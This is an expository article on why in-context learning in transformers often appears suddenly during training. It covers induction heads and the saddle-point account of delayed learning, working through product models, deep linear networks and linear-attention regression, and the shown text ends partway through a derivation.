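# Sudden improvements in in-context learning and the saddle-point explanation of delayed learning

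## What does a sudden improvement in in-context learning look like?

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to solve a task from examples in its input, with no change to the network's weights. The ability became well known through large language models, which can, for example, translate an English word into French after seeing a few other English words with their translations. It develops during training rather than being programmed in. In many experiments, the network benefits very little from examples in its input for a long stretch of training, then comes to benefit a great deal within a small part of the run.

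In one family of explanations, training starts near a saddle point or passes close to one. A saddle point is a setting of the weights where the slope of the error surface is zero but some directions still lead downhill. Whether these explanations are right depends on exactly what changes suddenly and on what has to form in the network before the improvement can happen.

### Gradient descent

A neural network computes its output from its input and a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicts its training data. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. If the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, the loss on that token is −ln *p*, measured in nats. The loss is 0.69 nats when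 *p* is one half and zero when *p* is 1.

The standard training method is gradient descent. The gradient ∇L(w) collects the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and each training step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t)$$

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. When η is small, one step lowers the loss by about η‖∇L‖², so where the gradient is ten times smaller, the loss falls a hundred times more slowly. This is only a guide, because practical training estimates the gradient from a small batch of data and often rescales the steps. Small gradients can still cause a loss plateau, a stretch of training in which the loss hardly falls.

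### In-context and in-weights learning

A language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because its training text contained that association many times and its weights now store it. This is in-weights learning. The right continuation of "dax 7, wug 3, dax" is 7. If somebody invented that pairing for this one prompt, the weights can't have stored it, so the model has to take the answer from the input, which is in-context learning.

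Many tasks can be solved either from context or from memorised labels, so experimenters often design data that rules out one method. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues showed a small network two handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a third character from one of the same two classes. They redrew the labels for every sequence, so memorising them was useless. When both methods work, a network may learn to use one and later stop using it. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024), a network trained on 20 common classes of character and 1,603 rare ones first classified the rare ones from context, but this ability faded as the amount of training data grew.

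### Attention

The networks in these experiments are mostly transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer keeps one vector for each token in its input, and every layer reads from these vectors and adds its output to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls each token's vector the residual stream. Attention moves information from one token's vector to another's.

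Each layer contains several attention heads working in parallel, and each head has its own matrices. From the vector $x_j$ at position *j*, the head computes a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. At the receiving position *i* it computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$. The dot product of query and key gives a score, which is high when the two vectors align, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

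$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Saying that a head "attends" to a token just means that $A_{ij}$ is large for that token. The queries and keys determine which tokens the head takes information from, and the value and output matrices determine what information it moves.

A single attention layer can make only limited use of context. Elhage and colleagues showed that a one-layer transformer with only attention amounts to a table of which token tends to follow which, plus a set of rules of the form "if A occurred earlier and the present token is B, make C more likely". Because these rules are stored in the weights, they can't cover a pairing that first appears in the prompt.

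### An induction head, layer by layer

Take the sequence A B C A and ask what comes next. If the earlier pattern repeats, the answer is B. An induction head is a pair of attention heads in successive layers that produces this answer for any A and B. (Many papers give the name to the second head alone and call the pair an induction circuit.)

The first layer contains a previous-token head. According to *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024), its query encodes the current position, its keys encode earlier positions, and the query matches the key from the position immediately before. The head then copies the identity of that earlier token into the current token's vector. In the second layer, the query at the final A encodes "A", and the keys come from what the first layer wrote.

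| Position | Token | Written there by layer 1 | Does its layer-2 key match the query "A"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing | no |
| 2 | B | "preceded by A" | yes |
| 3 | C | "preceded by B" | no |
| 4 | A | "preceded by C" | no |

The second head therefore attends to position 2. Its value and output matrices copy the token there, which raises the probability of B. A second version of the circuit gets the same result by using positions. Its first layer finds the earlier A and passes that token's position to the final A, and its second layer attends to the position right after the earlier A.

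An ordinary single layer cannot do this, because the attention score between the final A and the B at position 2 depends only on those two tokens and their positions. Position 2 holds no information about the token before it until an earlier layer writes it there. Two layers are enough. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer can approximate the basic induction rule, with an efficiency that does not depend on the length of the sequence. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't establish how long gradient descent takes to find them.

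### The observation of 2022

The puzzle comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They followed 34 transformers through one training run each. Most were small models of one to six layers, some with only attention layers and some that also had the feed-forward blocks that normally sit between them. Six were larger language models, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

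They scored in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token of the input minus the loss at the 50th. A model that benefits from earlier text predicts later tokens better, so the difference is negative, and they flip the sign when reporting it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain that each loss by itself mostly reflects general competence, while the difference isolates what the model gains from extra context. This measure covers more than solving a task from examples, since it also counts better prediction of a surname that recurs on the page.

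The score stayed below 0.15 nats early in training, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. A score of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average. The small models improved earlier, between about 1 and 3 billion tokens. Attention heads that pass a test for induction on repeated random tokens appeared in the same window. One-layer models didn't develop these heads and gained little in-context learning ability.

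The training loss also showed the change. A loss curve normally flattens steadily during training, but within the window it steepened for a while before flattening again. Olsson and colleagues call this the bump, and they found no other place where the curve departs from its usual shape. Since the curve averages over a huge number of predictions, anything visible on it must affect many of them. In a passage from *Harry Potter*, for example, the models became better during the transition at finishing "Dursleys" after the name had already occurred, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

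The jump looked much the same with choices other than tokens 50 and 500, and with a second dataset made up only of books. Olsson and colleagues also write that the timing of the jump doesn't match any scheduled change in the training settings. In the small models, however, the learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, which falls inside the range they give for those models. The jump also doesn't seem to need a burst of special text. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced the training samples with the most influence on induction heads and found them spread evenly over training, even though the induction scores jumped.

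It is harder to tell how sharp the change was in the larger models, because Olsson and colleagues had at most 15 snapshots of each, with the number of training steps roughly doubling from one snapshot to the next. A window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is about as wide as the gap between two snapshots.

The most informative experiment changed the architecture. If the missing ingredient is a key that encodes the preceding token, one can build it in. Olsson and colleagues gave each head *h* a trainable number $\alpha^h$ and mixed every key with the key before it:

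$$k^h_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k^h_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\bigr)\,k^h_{j-1}$$

Here σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With this "smeared key", the key at B already contains some of A, and one layer can do the work of two. If induction heads drive the improvement, one-layer models should now acquire it and deeper models should acquire it sooner. Both things happened. (Olsson and colleagues write that the shift occurs in "two-layer and larger models", but they present smeared-key models only at one and two layers.)

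In this experiment, the delay shrank when the network had one part fewer to build, even though the task and the training data stayed the same. Any explanation of the delay has to account for that. The result is weaker evidence about what in-context learning consists of in large models. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models took away almost all of their in-context learning, but Olsson and colleagues did not run that test on the full-scale models. They also suggest that when in-context learning suddenly improves, the network may be learning how to combine layers in general, and induction heads may be just one of several results.

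They thought the transition must correspond to "some very large feature in the loss landscape of transformers", but did not say what it was. The saddle-point explanation is a proposal for what that feature is.

### Sudden along which axis, and in what quantity

In that experiment, the horizontal axis is training time for one network in a single run on one dataset. Other work reports sudden gains on plots where each point is a different network and the horizontal axis is the number of classes or tasks in training. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) varied the training data and found that in-context learning appeared only when examples of the same class came in bursts and many classes were rare. Raising the number of classes strengthened in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning.

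Abilities can also improve suddenly as model size increases. Olsson and colleagues cite the work on GPT-3, in which arithmetic improved abruptly from one model size to the next while the overall loss fell predictably. Their own in-context learning score, by contrast, is about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters.

A trained network can also improve without further training when its context contains more text or more examples. Before the transition, the loss largely stopped improving beyond about the 50th token of the input, but after the transition it kept improving past that point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents a schematic diagram relating task diversity, context length and architecture to whether a network memorises or generalises from context.

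The saddle-point explanation describes the path that the weights take during a single training run, so it doesn't directly explain jumps along the other axes. It could explain some of them indirectly. Suppose a researcher trains ten models of different sizes and stops them all at the same step. If the larger models leave their plateaus sooner, a plot of final score against size will show a jump between the largest model still on its plateau and the smallest one that has left it. A threshold in the number of tasks could arise in the same way, or it could reflect a real change in which solution training reaches. The final scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these two cases.

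The quantity on the vertical axis matters just as much. If the probability of the correct answer to a two-choice question rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the loss falls only from 0.71 to 0.67 nats, while accuracy on that question goes from zero to 100 per cent. Conversely, a rise from 0.6 to 0.99 cuts the loss sharply but leaves accuracy unchanged. Some reported leaps in ability come from using an all-or-nothing measure, as Barez and colleagues note, but sharp changes also appear in continuous measures. The loss is the relevant measure for the saddle-point explanation because gradient descent computes its steps from the loss, not from accuracy.

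In the character task of Singh and colleagues, loss and accuracy show the same pattern. The network had five possible labels, so random guessing would give 20 per cent accuracy. It soon reached about 50 per cent and a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is what a network gets by assigning equal probability to the two labels in the input. It stayed at that level for a while, then the loss dropped almost to zero and accuracy reached 99.99 per cent. Singh and colleagues remark that the plateau may indicate a saddle point.

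In language models, total loss keeps falling before the bump because the model is still learning other things from text, while the in-context score stays low. If the whole gradient were close to zero, that other learning would stall too. The saddle-point explanation therefore has to be narrower for language models. The gradient would be small in the particular directions that build the circuit, while the rest of the network keeps improving.

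## Why does training near a saddle point stall and then speed up?

Training improves suddenly only if early progress makes later progress faster. Small gradients alone don't explain this, because training on an evenly gentle slope is slow from beginning to end. Neural networks can speed up because they multiply weights together. Each layer works on the output of the layer before it, so a good change in one layer helps only to the extent that the other layers already pass the signal on.

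### Slopes, saddles and degenerate saddles

For a small change δ in the weights, the loss near a point *w* is approximately

$$L(w+\delta) \approx L(w) + \nabla L(w)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

The Hessian matrix *H* contains the second derivatives of the loss, which describe how the loss surface curves. Each eigenvalue of *H* gives the curvature along one direction, and is positive if the surface curves upwards and negative if it curves downwards.

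At a saddle point the gradient term is zero, so any decrease in the loss must come from the higher-order terms. At a strict saddle, *H* has a negative eigenvalue −λ, and a step of length δ along the corresponding eigenvector lowers the loss by about ½λδ². At a degenerate saddle, *H* has no negative eigenvalue, so the loss can decrease only through terms of third order or higher, which the formula above omits. Close to the saddle this decrease is much smaller, because when δ is 0.01, δ² is one ten-thousandth and δ³ is one millionth.

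A shallow gradient is a small but non-zero slope. It also makes training slow, but there need not be any stationary point nearby.

### Fitting the number 1

The smallest example is a model that outputs a single number *u* and must learn the value 1, with loss ½(1 − *u*)². The model can store *u* as one weight *a*, as a product *ab* of two weights, or as a product *abc* of three. All three can fit the target exactly, and every weight starts at 0.01. Time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, and the steps are small enough that the weights follow a smooth path (gradient flow). At a learning rate of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 steps.

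With a single weight *a*, d*a*/d*t* = 1 − *a*. The learning speed depends only on the remaining error, which is largest at the start, so there is no delay.

With two factors, the chain rule multiplies the error by the other factor:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(1-ab)$$

The error is still close to 1 at the start, but *b* is only 0.01, so *a* moves about a hundred times more slowly than it would alone. The same holds for *b*. To follow the product *u* = *ab*, add the contributions of both factors:

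$$\frac{du}{dt} = b\,\frac{da}{dt} + a\,\frac{db}{dt} = (a^2+b^2)(1-u)$$

Because *a* and *b* start equal and obey the same equation, they stay equal, and *a*² + *b*² is the same as 2*u*. This gives

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(1-u), \qquad u(t) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1}{u_0}-1\right)e^{-2t}}$$

where *u*₀ is the starting value of the product. This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population that grows exponentially until it runs out of room. While *u* is small it grows in proportion to its own size, and as it nears 1 the factor 1 − *u* slows it down. It reaches one half at time ½ ln(1/*u*₀ − 1), which is 4.6 for *u*₀ = 0.0001.

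With three equal factors, da/dt = *a*²(1 − *a*³). While *a* is small, this is close to da/dt = *a*², whose solution is 1/*a* = 100 − *t*. After 50 units of time, each factor has only doubled to 0.02, and the loss has fallen from 0.499999 to 0.499992. After 90 units, the factors are near 0.1 and their product is still only about 0.001. The product then climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 between times 98 and 100.

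| Model | Time to reach half the target, factors starting at 0.01 | The same, starting at 0.001 | Time from 10% to 90% of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| *ab* | 4.6 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| *abc* | 99 | 999 | 2.0 |

The rise takes about the same time in every row, so adding factors lengthens only the delay before it. On a plot of the whole run, the three-factor model therefore seems to learn instantly.

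The waits differ because the loss has a different shape near zero in each model. With two factors, the loss is ½ − *ab* + ½*a*²*b*², and its gradient is zero at the origin, where *a* = *b* = 0. The −*ab* term makes the loss fall if the factors move away from zero with the same sign and rise if they move away with opposite signs, so the origin is a strict saddle. With three factors, the loss is ½ − *abc* + ½*a*²*b*²*c*². Its second derivatives are also all zero at the origin, which makes the origin a degenerate saddle. The loss of the one-weight model has a slope of −1 at zero and no saddle.

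A shallow gradient can slow training without a later speedup. If we shrink the single-weight model's loss to 0.005(1 − *a*)², the slope at the start is about 0.01, as small as the slope for each weight in the two-factor model. The model takes 68 units of time to reach half the target, and 220 units to go from 10% to 90% of it, because its learning never speeds up. A gentle slope that leads to a steep one could still produce a plateau and a drop without a saddle, so we can't tell from the shape of a loss curve which of the two caused it. How the delay changes with the starting weights is better evidence.

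### How long the escape takes

Escape time is how long training takes to leave the neighbourhood of a saddle. Suppose the weights start at a distance *x*₀ from a strict saddle along its downhill direction. The distance grows as dx/dt = λ*x*, which is exponential growth, and it reaches a fixed distance θ after

$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\theta}{x_0}$$

In the two-factor model, making the starting value *x*₀ ten times smaller adds a fixed 2.3 units to the escape time. At the three-factor saddle, dx/dt = *x*² gives an escape time of 1/*x*₀ − 1/θ, so the same change makes the wait about ten times longer. For *r* > 2 factors, the wait grows as (1/*x*₀)ʳ⁻². With four factors and *x*₀ = 0.01, escape would take about 5,000 units of time.

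This may also explain why the delay shrank in Olsson and colleagues' smeared-key experiment, where the network had one part fewer to build. If the missing parts multiply one another, removing one can shorten the wait from 99 units of time to 4.6, even though the task is the same. But the number of parts matters only if they all start small. If *a* starts at 1 and *b* at 0.01, the product reaches one half after about 0.6 units, because the large factor gives the small one a strong gradient from the beginning.

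*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) proves that the same rule holds in fully connected networks with smooth nonlinear activation functions. The weights in the first *r* layers start at a small scale ε, and those in the remaining layers start at ordinary size. As ε shrinks, the escape time stays constant for *r* = 1, grows as ln(1/ε) for *r* = 2, and grows as (1/ε)^(*r* − 2) for larger *r*. The total depth changes only the constant factor.

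The proof works because small weights keep the signals small, and a smooth activation function is almost linear for small signals. In the product model, *a*² − *b*² never changes during training, so neither factor can grow much without the other. Rawal and DeWeese show that the same rule holds approximately for the sizes of neighbouring layers until the network has escaped, so one growing quantity can represent all the small layers. They tested the result in simulations with one to six small layers. For each number of layers, they fitted one constant at the smallest ε, and the formula closely predicted the escape times at the other values of ε.

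The theorem covers squared loss, a single output and gradient flow. It also requires the target to have some linear correlation with the input, and the escape time is inversely proportional to the strength of that correlation. In-context tasks may lack this correlation. If the rule changes at random from prompt to prompt, the correct answer can have zero average correlation with the raw input, and the network gets no signal until it combines several parts of the prompt.

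Training could in principle get stuck at a saddle forever. In the two-factor model, starting at *a* = 0.01 and *b* = −0.01 leads straight into the saddle. But even a tiny deviation from that path grows. Rawal and DeWeese cite a general result that gradient descent from random weights almost surely avoids strict saddles. Other results in their review show that gradient descent without noise can take exponentially long to get past a series of saddles, and that adding noise speeds up the escape if the surface has negative curvature, which a degenerate saddle may lack.

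### Deep linear networks

The product model describes exactly how some real networks learn. One example is a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row, with no nonlinear function between them. With two matrices, the output is $W_2W_1x$. A single matrix could compute the same function, so depth adds nothing to what the network can represent, but it changes the training because the gradient for each matrix contains the other matrix.

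Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this training problem. They describe the task by the correlations between inputs and outputs, and a standard factorisation (the singular value decomposition) splits these correlations into separate modes. Each mode links one pattern in the input to one pattern in the output and has a strength *s*. If the input features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the starting weights line up with the modes, each mode learns independently of the others. The network's progress *u* on a mode then follows

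$$\frac{du}{dt} = N\,u^{\,2-2/N}\,(s-u)$$

where *N* is the number of weight matrices. For *N* = 2 and *s* = 1 this is the logistic equation derived above, and for *N* = 3 it is the three-factor model. The state in which all modes are zero is an unstable fixed point, meaning that nothing moves there but any small push in the right direction grows.

A mode's strength affects its delay as well as its final value. With two matrices, a mode of strength *s* that starts at *u*₀ reaches half its final value after a time of about ln(*s*/*u*₀)/(2*s*), so strong modes are learned first. Suppose one mode has strength 1, another has strength 0.25, and both start at 0.0001. The strong mode reaches 90% of its final value at time 5.7, but the weak one doesn't reach 10% until time 11.3. The loss starts at 0.53, drops to around 0.03, and stays close to that level until the weak mode has grown noticeably.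 Both modes improve throughout, but the weak mode's early growth is too small to see in a plot of the total loss.

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this mutual amplification between layers the dynamical feedback principle. In their version, input features can differ in how often they are active, and the delay is inversely proportional to that frequency, so a feature that is active a tenth as often has ten times the delay, all else equal. When many modes have closely spaced delays, the separate jumps can add up to a smooth curve.

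Nam and colleagues argue that researchers should study such layered linear models first and add nonlinear activations later. Their best evidence comes from a two-layer nonlinear network trained on many parity problems (deciding whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones), some much more frequent than others. A product model calibrated only on the first problem predicted when the network would learn the rest. However, the model had the parity functions built in, so it doesn't explain how the network discovers them.

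### From one saddle to the next

In the two-mode example, training pauses at a loss of 0.03 for the same reason it pauses at the start, because the weights are close to a saddle point. The network has learned the strong mode, so that part of the gradient is zero, and the weights for the weak mode are still so small that their gradient is close to zero too. If the weak mode's weights were exactly zero, training would stop here even though a better solution exists. Training that moves from one saddle to the next, with a plateau at each and a drop in loss between them, is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

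Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, studied training without carefully aligned starting weights. They trained a four-layer linear network to reconstruct a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3 (a matrix that is the sum of three simple patterns). The loss had three plateaus, and the network's matrix gained one rank at a time. They conjecture that this always happens as the starting weights shrink towards zero.

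The proof covers only the first stage, from the saddle at zero to a saddle of rank 1, and for networks of more than three layers the result is guaranteed only with a probability of at least one half. Two obstacles prevent extending the proof to later stages. The weights might approach the next saddle from a direction that doesn't lead out again, and in deep networks the loss surface is shaped differently around later saddles than around the one at zero.

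Jacot and colleagues also worked out when the weights start near a saddle. If the variance of the starting weights shrinks faster than 1/width as the network gets wider, a wide network starts close to a saddle and far from any perfect solution. If the variance shrinks more slowly, the network starts close to a perfect solution, and its loss falls quickly with no plateau. Many common initialisation schemes use a variance proportional to 1/width, which is the boundary between these two cases. Jacot and colleagues' simulations at this boundary still showed plateaus, but the plateaus didn't get longer with width.

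Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, trace the series of saddles to the fact that a large network contains smaller ones. Once a network with one hidden unit has reached its best possible weights, we can add a second unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. Changing the new unit's incoming weights has no effect while its outgoing weights are zero, and vice versa. All gradients are therefore zero, even though the larger network could do better. This makes the small network's best solution a stationary point of the large one and, under mild conditions, a saddle.

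A network can also keep behaving much like a smaller one as it moves between saddle points during training. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they remain identical and act as one unit. A unit whose weights are all zero stays at zero. Random starting weights never meet these conditions exactly, so the network comes close to them only if some part of it grows much faster than the rest. Zhang and colleagues found two ways this can happen in two-layer networks.

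In linear networks, the strongest direction in the data outgrows the others in all units at once. If all directions are equally strong, the network learns them together and only the initial plateau remains. In networks where each unit's contribution is quadratic in its incoming weights, one unit outgrows the others because it happened to start larger. For example, if units grow according to dv/dt = v² and one starts at 0.010 and another at 0.008, the larger one reaches 1 at time 99, when the smaller one is still below 0.04. Adding units narrows the gaps between the largest starting values, which shortens the plateaus in these networks but has little effect in linear ones.

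Training doesn't always proceed in stages. A two-layer network with the tanh activation function and small starting weights also begins by growing along a single direction, but it isn't limited to behaving like a one-unit network, and Zhang and colleagues expect that it won't generally move from saddle to saddle. Rawal and DeWeese found that a network with a single output leaves its first saddle once, with all the features of the target growing together. Training also doesn't have to start near a saddle. When Zhang and colleagues gave a linear network large starting weights of low rank, the loss fell immediately and the plateaus came later.

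It is less clear how much of this applies to transformers. Zhang and colleagues' analysis of the training path includes linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. With softmax, setting a head's query and key weights to zero does not switch it off, because the head then averages over its whole input. Duplicating a head and dividing its output weights between the two copies can still create a stationary point, but Zhang and colleagues report that the saddles their networks visited in training were not of this kind.

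### Random directions and the rank of the target

In the product model, every factor starts with the right sign and only needs to grow. Weight matrices start out pointing in random directions, and this adds another stage to the curve. Suppose the target is a matrix $ab^{\top}$ built from two fixed vectors, and the model is $pq^{\top}$ with learned vectors *p* and *q*. For half the squared error, gradient flow gives

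$$\frac{dp}{dt} = (b\cdot q)\,a - |q|^2\,p, \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = (a\cdot p)\,b - |p|^2\,q$$

The term (*b*·*q*)*a* pulls *p* towards its target, but the pull is weak when *q* is poorly aligned with *b*. The term −|*q*|²*p* shrinks *p*. Two random directions in 100 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.1, so the shrinking usually dominates at first. The loss falls as the model's random output fades, then levels off near the saddle at *p* = *q* = 0. Meanwhile, the small correct parts of *p* and *q* reinforce each other, as the two factors did, until the loss drops sharply again. In this case, training starts away from the saddle and moves towards it before escaping.

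The rank of the target affects how much correct signal the model starts with. On average, a random vector in 100 dimensions has 1% of its squared length along a single target direction, 10% within a space of ten target directions, and all of it within the full space. A model learning a low-rank target therefore has little signal to amplify at first, and its progress takes longer to speed up. For a full-rank target, any starting direction is partly useful. The model also learns different parts of the target at different times, which makes any remaining jumps more gradual.

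Simulations with 100-dimensional vectors agree with this at the lowest and highest ranks. Targets of rank 1 produce a plateau and then a sudden drop, while targets of rank 100 produce a smooth decline. But the plateau was longer at rank 10 than at rank 1, which the number of useful directions at the start can't explain.

Small informal experiments have also varied the training method:

- With Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, the plateau came back for targets of full rank. This is surprising, because the rescaling should make up for small gradients. In the noise-free product model, steps of constant size would take every factor from 0.01 to 1 in the same time, whether there are two factors or three. One guess is that under Adam several learned vectors grow towards the same part of the target and then have to separate, but this rests on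 very few runs.
- With cross-entropy, the kind of loss that language models use, a target of rank 2 gave two plateaus. At rank 10 the model had trouble reaching the best solution, and at full rank the curve stayed smooth.
- Weight decay, which constantly pulls all weights towards zero, prolonged the early shrinking.

In the product model, weight decay can prevent learning as well as delay it. With a decay rate *k* and three equal factors, early training follows da/dt = *a*² − *ka*, which is negative whenever *a* is below *k*. If the factors start at 0.01 and *k* is 0.02, they shrink to zero and the model never learns, because decay has turned the degenerate saddle into a local minimum. With two factors, decay only lowers the growth rate from 1 to 1 − *k*, so weak decay delays the escape but doesn't prevent it.

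An attention head could plausibly show such delays because its query and key matrices act only through their product, and so do its value and output matrices. A toy model of a head combines the two products as (*AB*) ⊗ (*CD*), and its loss is the squared distance from a target of the same form. The useful part of the gradient for *A* is proportional to the overlap between the learned *CD* and its target, which starts close to zero and can have either sign. Training can still succeed if the sign is wrong, because reversing the signs of both products leaves the head unchanged, so there are several correct solutions. In simulations with rank-2 matrices, the loss stays on a long plateau and then drops abruptly.

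The toy model leaves out the softmax and compares the weights with a known answer, whereas a real head learns only from errors in the network's predictions. The softmax makes a real head average over the context before it has learned anything, so the value and output matrices can start to improve while the query and key matrices are still random. This could shorten the delay considerably, much as the product *ab* grew quickly when one of its factors was already large.

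## Do saddle points explain the delay in in-context linear regression?

In-context linear regression resembles real training more than the toy attention head does, because an attention layer receives worked examples of a rule and learns only from its prediction errors. The task is also simple enough that, for attention without the softmax, researchers have located the stationary points and calculated how long training stays near them.

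Saddle points explain the delay in these models, but the length of the delay depends heavily on how the weights inside an attention head multiply one another. One version of the model learns the same task with no saddle point and no plateau.

### The task

Each training sequence has its own hidden rule, a vector of coefficients *c* drawn from a standard normal distribution. The sequence lists *N* inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, each a vector of *D* numbers, together with their outputs $y_n = c \cdot x_n$. It ends with a query $x_q$, and the network has to predict $c \cdot x_q$. Memorising rules doesn't help, because *c* changes with every sequence.

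The network receives the sequence as a grid with one column per example, which holds $x_n$ with $y_n$ beneath it. The query's column has a zero where the answer would go. Without the softmax, an attention head scores each example by how well $x_n$ matches the query, multiplies the score by the output $y_n$, and averages the results:

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} v\,y_n\,(x_n^{\top} U x_q) = v\,\beta^{\top} U x_q, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} y_n x_n$$

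Here *v* is the head's value weight and *U* is the product of its key and query matrices. Suppose the inputs are single numbers and the hidden rule is *y* = 3*x*. The examples (1, 3) and (2, 6) give β = (3 + 12)/2 = 7.5. The average squared input is 2.5, so a head with *vU* = 1/2.5 correctly predicts 3$x_q$. The same weights would work for *y* = −5*x*, because they encode only the typical spread of the inputs, and the rule comes from the prompt. With several input dimensions and long prompts, the ideal *vU* is the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix Λ.

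This task is easier than predicting text in one respect. Each input shares a column with its output, so the network doesn't need a previous-token head to pair them.

The network also gets a training signal from the first step onward. Attention multiplies an output, its input and the query together, and that product correlates with the answer even though no single entry of the grid does. So a missing signal can't explain the delay in these models.

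### One drop when keys and queries share a matrix

Zhang, Singh and colleagues studied two versions of this model in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (2025), a year before the saddle-to-saddle paper by Zhang, Saxe and Latham. In the first version, the trainable parameters of each head are *v* and a single merged matrix *U*, a simplification used in many theoretical papers.

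The prediction then depends on the data only through the *D*² products of an entry of β with an entry of $x_q$. If we treat those products as the inputs, the attention layer is a two-layer linear network with one hidden unit per head, where the entries of *U* are the first-layer weights and the values of *v* are the second-layer weights. Both networks compute the same function from the same weights, so they train identically from any shared starting point and with any shared optimiser. Zhang and colleagues trained both with *D* = 4, *N* = 31 and eight heads, and the loss curves matched.

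This network has only two kinds of stationary point. One is the point where all the weights are zero, and the other is the set of weights that reach the lowest possible loss. The zero point is a strict saddle, because *v* and *U* multiply each other as *a* and *b* did in the two-factor model. If the weights in each layer start with overall size $w_0$, training escapes after about

$$t \approx \frac{1}{\lVert\Lambda^2\rVert}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_0}, \qquad \lVert\Lambda^2\rVert = \sqrt{\lambda_1^4 + \dots + \lambda_D^4}$$

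where $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ are the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, and time has the same units as in the product model. The principal directions are the perpendicular directions in which the inputs vary independently (the eigenvectors of Λ).

When every direction has variance 1 and the starting weights are very small, the whole run has an exact solution. The prediction is always *g*(*t*) β·$x_q$, and training changes only the number *g*:

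$$g(t) = \frac{e^{2\sqrt{D}\,t}}{\left(1+\frac{1+D}{N}\right)\left(e^{2\sqrt{D}\,t}-1\right)+\frac{\sqrt{D}}{w_0^2}}$$

This is the S-shaped logistic curve again, rescaled. With *D* = 4, *N* = 31 and $w_0$ = 0.01, *g* starts at 0.00005 and ends at 0.86. It reaches half its final value at about time 2.4, or 3.6 if $w_0$ is 0.001. The loss completes half its fall slightly earlier, at about 2.2 and 3.4. For both values of $w_0$, *g* takes only 1.1 units of time to climb from 10% to 90% of its final value.

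The spread of the inputs affects the escape time more than the starting size does here. If each of the four directions has variance ¼ instead of 1, ‖Λ²‖ falls from 2 to ⅛ and the escape takes 16 times as long.

In this example, the loss levels off at about 14% of its starting value, although ordinary least squares would recover the rule exactly from 31 noise-free examples in four dimensions. The trained layer is less accurate because its weights contain the average covariance of the inputs, while the 31 inputs in any one prompt have a slightly different covariance. Zhang and colleagues describe the final network as approximately performing least squares, and the approximation improves as prompts get longer.

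Adding heads to this version does not add drops in the loss. When the weights start small, gradient flow keeps the matrices *U* of all heads nearly parallel, so eight heads behave like one. If the variances are unequal, the matrices change direction together during training. On the plateau they line up with Λ², which gives a direction of variance 0.4 sixteen times as much weight as one of variance 0.1. The final solution for long prompts is Λ⁻¹, which gives the higher-variance direction a quarter as much weight as the other. The matrices can therefore change direction considerably during a single drop in the loss.

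### Several drops when keys and queries are separate

Real attention heads train the key and query matrices separately. In the simplest case each matrix has rank one, so head *i* has one key vector $k_i$, one query vector $q_i$ and one value weight $v_i$:

$$\hat y = \sum_i v_i\,(\beta\cdot k_i)\,(q_i\cdot x_q)$$

With at least *D* heads, this version can represent the same predictions as the merged one, and both end training at the same solution, but they reach it by very different paths. In this version, each term is a product of three small quantities, so the saddle at zero is degenerate.

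There are also many more stationary points. Zhang and colleagues show that training can stop at any function that handles some subset of the principal directions correctly and ignores the rest. There are 2ᴰ such functions, or sixteen for *D* = 4. From small starting weights, training passes only *D* + 1 of them, learning the direction with the largest variance first, then the next largest, and so on.

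Training slows at each of these points for the same reason as in the two-mode example, with unused heads in place of the weak mode. Consider an unused head whose key and query both point along direction *d* and have the same size as its value weight *v*. That size follows

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda_d^2\,v^2 - \lambda_d^3\left(1+\frac{1+S/\lambda_d}{N}\right)v^5$$

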